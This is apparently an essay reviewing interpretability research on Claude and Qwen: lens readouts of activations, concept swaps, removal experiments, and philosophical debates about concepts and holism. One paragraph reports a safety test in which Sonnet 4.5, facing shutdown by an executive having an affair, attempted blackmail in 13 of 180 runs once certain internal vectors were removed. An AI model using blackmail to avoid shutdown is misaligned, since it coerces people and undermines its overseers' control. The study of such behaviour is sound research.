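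Nanda's own replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, was less clear. Swapping the intermediate step had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The results for translation and recognising misspelled words replicated, but those for rhyme planning and arithmetic did not. He says experimental error or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain these failures. Anthropic invited the commentary and gave him an early draft, but the replication is valuable because outsiders can't examine Claude's activations.

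### One vector for several questions

A concept should be useful for many inferences. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts about the capital, language and continent of France. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first 76 times, or 101 times when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed most often when the original word's lens vector was only weakly present.

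The result shows that one direction has the right effect on several kinds of question, which is what an inferential role requires. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the model must use one shared representation of the country, because if there were several copies, the swap would have changed at most one answer. This does not follow, because the researchers made the swap at every token and across many layers, so it could have altered several similar copies. The swap also succeeded only 40% of the time, so other representations could also play a large part.

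The clearest results show that the swap does not affect every use of a concept. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages that never named the language, and swapped the model's internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens detected "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, so a readout can be accurate even when the model is not using that representation for the task.

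In a similar experiment on counting characters, the model continued a text with a fixed line width. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

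An earlier Claude model represented character counts along a curve when deciding where to break lines. If Sonnet 4.5 does the same, it represents character counts in two formats, a continuous one for this routine task and a more word-like one for answering questions.

### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens vectors at each token across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely outputs to avoid just deleting its next word. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, judge grammar, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice exam questions. With the strongest version of the removal, its accuracy on questions that required an unwritten intermediate step fell almost to zero. It also did worse than the intact Haiku 4.5 at translation, summaries, analogies and trivia questions.

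The researchers interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing. They also suggest defining a language model's automatic tasks as those that do not need the J-space. Under that definition, it would be trivially true that automatic tasks survive.

Another explanation is that the surviving tasks mostly involve choosing or copying an answer, whereas the damaged ones involve producing new words. The lens selects vectors for their effect on future words, and sparing the next word does not protect later ones. But results on mathematics problems are evidence against this explanation. The removal did much less harm when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it gave only an answer, although writing out the reasoning takes many more words. The written steps seem to partly substitute for the lens vectors.

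### Would any activation look like words?

The lens has one vector for each token, so it returns tokens whatever the activation contains. If an activation contained a detailed picture of a beach, the lens might still return "sand", "waves" and "sun". The fact that the lens returns words is therefore no evidence that the activation has a word-like format.

The construction does not guarantee the results of the swaps, though, especially those that used independently obtained vectors. Nanda asks why the lens matches the model's own representations well enough to be useful. His answer is that many parts of a network need to use the same direction for a concept like basketball, and the direction that leads to the word "basketball" is a natural choice. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that a language model's internal format is close to words because words are its only output. If that is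 right, a system that acts by moving a body might rely less on word-like representations.

The lens still gives a distorted list of concepts. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues, in the same set of commentaries, point out that "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may each have their own token, while "sheepdog" may have none. There is also no token for a dog as the one acting rather than the one acted on. They also warn that lens vectors may have unusually wide effects inside the network simply because the lens selects vectors with large effects.

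The labels the lens can give depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's tokens include Chinese phrases that mean "what does this mean?", and Nanda's team found them active on ambiguous sentences. Pushing activations away from these phrases made the model worse at recognising puns, though removing the phrases' directions had little effect. A model without such tokens could be in the same state, but the lens would have no label for it.

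The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see a different sign of symbols in the "spiky" lens readouts, in which a few tokens score far higher than the rest. They would expect this pattern from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. It is weak evidence, because a continuous quantity can also produce a spiky readout. For a line of 40 characters, the lens returned "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". A position on a curve would look much like this if one could describe it only with number words.

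A test with mixed inputs is more informative because its main measurement does not use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", Gurnee and colleagues replaced the vector for a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors. As the proportions changed, the activation in early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the model, it instead stayed close to one country and then switched sharply to the other, as a discrete symbol should. But there is nothing between two countries to represent, and perhaps nothing between two weekdays, so testing temperatures or shades of colour in the same way would reveal more.

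Dehaene and Naccache also doubt that 25 active lens vectors amount to 25 concepts, since many are redundant. When the model read a list that began with "shark", the lens returned "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine". After eight animals, it returned many animal words that were not yet on the list. This seems to fit Hume's account, in which the general idea of an animal consists of one particular idea with many others ready to follow. The model may instead have a single vector for animals that overlaps with the lens vectors for whales, dogs and the rest. Because the lens can only return tokens, it would show the same list in both cases.

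### Which requirements the vectors meet

Lens vectors can be active for things the text doesn't mention. The vector for "spider" was active although the word appeared nowhere in the text. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, and the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The swap experiments are good evidence that lens vectors play a role in inference, at least in Claude and for short chains of reasoning.

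They also bear on Gauker's complaint that sorting things is not the same as judging them. When the model only had to predict the next word of a story, it correctly used the past tense, but "past" did not appear in the lens. It did appear when the researchers asked the model when the events took place. The model could therefore respond correctly to a property without representing it in the form it used to answer questions about that property.

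The case for counting the recovered units as concepts is weakest on recombination. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not record which number goes with which animal, and the researchers accept that the lens would miss any such structure. The equations fitted to GPT-OSS did recover roles, but nobody has yet shown that lens vectors fill them. The readout also does not mark negation. Telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept more active than not mentioning it, so the same word can appear whether the model is told to think of something or to avoid it.

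The best case for studying misapplication is a test in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the emails, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the lens vectors for these and related words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The emails were fake, so the model had applied the words correctly. If the same vectors were active for genuine emails and the model behaved as if nothing were at stake, it would be natural to call that a mistake. Nanda cautions that removing the vectors may work partly by stopping the model from writing such words in its reasoning.

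Arithmetic would provide a cleaner test. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in order in Opus 4.5. Suppose a model answered 51 and the lens showed 22 where 21 should be. The answer would follow from the 22, since 22 × 2 + 7 = 51, and the 22 would be wrong by the rules of addition, whatever had triggered the representation.

### Features as a basis for understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, set a lower standard. They argue that a basic form of conceptual understanding consists in connecting the different ways one thing can appear. A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in Japanese and in photographs makes such a connection, so on their view a model with that feature has some conceptual understanding of the bridge. Knowing facts about the bridge and grasping general principles are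 further levels of understanding, which depend on connections between features.

The obvious objection is that a smoke alarm also responds in the same way to many kinds of fire, yet has no concept of fire. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that an alarm does nothing further with its signal, while a model can connect a feature to others. That is a good reply, but it means that having a concept depends largely on the feature's connections. The Spanish passages suggest that this is correct, since the same vector was active in every task but made a difference in only some. A feature may therefore be a necessary part of a concept but not a complete concept.

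### Do features refute holism about meaning?

Holism about meaning is the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to all the other words in a language. Whether a format is holistic is a separate question. Language models once seemed to support holism about meaning, because they learn each word from its relations to others. Features appear to count against it, because if an activation is a sum of separate components, each with its own meaning, then each component seems to have its meaning independently of the others.

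The philosopher Grindrod (March 2026) argues that features do not refute holism. The anti-holist argument depends on the premise that separate vehicles must have independent meanings, which is doubtful. A chess bishop is a separate piece of wood, but it is a bishop because of its role in the whole game. A holist can likewise say that the lens vector for "China" represents China because later layers use it to produce "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia".

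An opponent can answer that the vector produces those words because it already means China. Fodor also objected to holism on the grounds that if every connection contributes to meaning, learning one new fact about China changes the concept, and no two people ever share it. Holists usually reply that people's concepts only have to be similar. The swaps show that a format can have separate parts even if the meanings of those parts depend on one another, but they do not settle this dispute, since both sides expect the same answers.

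### Readable directions and the model's own units

The weak feature hypothesis is that networks represent some properties as directions. The strong one is that features are the units from which a network builds all its computation. Smith (2024), in *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong*, objects to inferring the second from the first. A direction is readable if activity along it varies reliably with some property, but it is a unit of computation only if later steps operate on it. Many things about a system vary reliably with a property even though no later step operates on them.

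The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an example of the opposite case. The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was true and helped predict the rival program's moves, but its code contained no such rule. A network could likewise behave as if it had a concept without having a feature for it.

Defenders of features can point to interventions, which test whether later steps in the computation depend on a direction. The swaps in Claude are among their best evidence, but the swaps support a claim only about particular tasks. The computation relied on "Spanish" when the model named an author, but "Spanish" played no detectable part when the model continued the passage. In the line-break case, the network probably does represent the count, but in a form the lens can't read, which makes the case different from Dennett's.

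### Discovered or constructed?

Structuralists hold that a system represents something by having a structure that matches it, as the similarities among colour vectors can match those among colours. Researchers can therefore look for matching structures, but they also have reason to doubt the matches they find. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that, given enough objects, one can always define relations among them that match any structure. With thousands of numbers in each activation, a method can therefore find a structure partly because of how it searches. Examples that raise this concern include dictionaries that change with their starting weights and a lens whose units come from a tokenizer.

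The best reply is to count only relations that the network itself uses. When attention rotates one curve of character counts to align it with another, the order of points on the curve affects where the network breaks the line, so researchers did not invent that order. It also helps when different methods agree. Gurnee and colleagues found the intermediate steps of the arithmetic problem at the same depths when they replaced the lens with vectors from average activations.

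On this reply, researchers can discover some things about a representation and construct others. They discover the effect of a swap on an answer, while the lens's list of tokens depends partly on their own choices. It is still an open question whether Claude has a discrete unit for "spider" or a region that the lens labels with that word, because swapping one animal for another would give the same result in either case.
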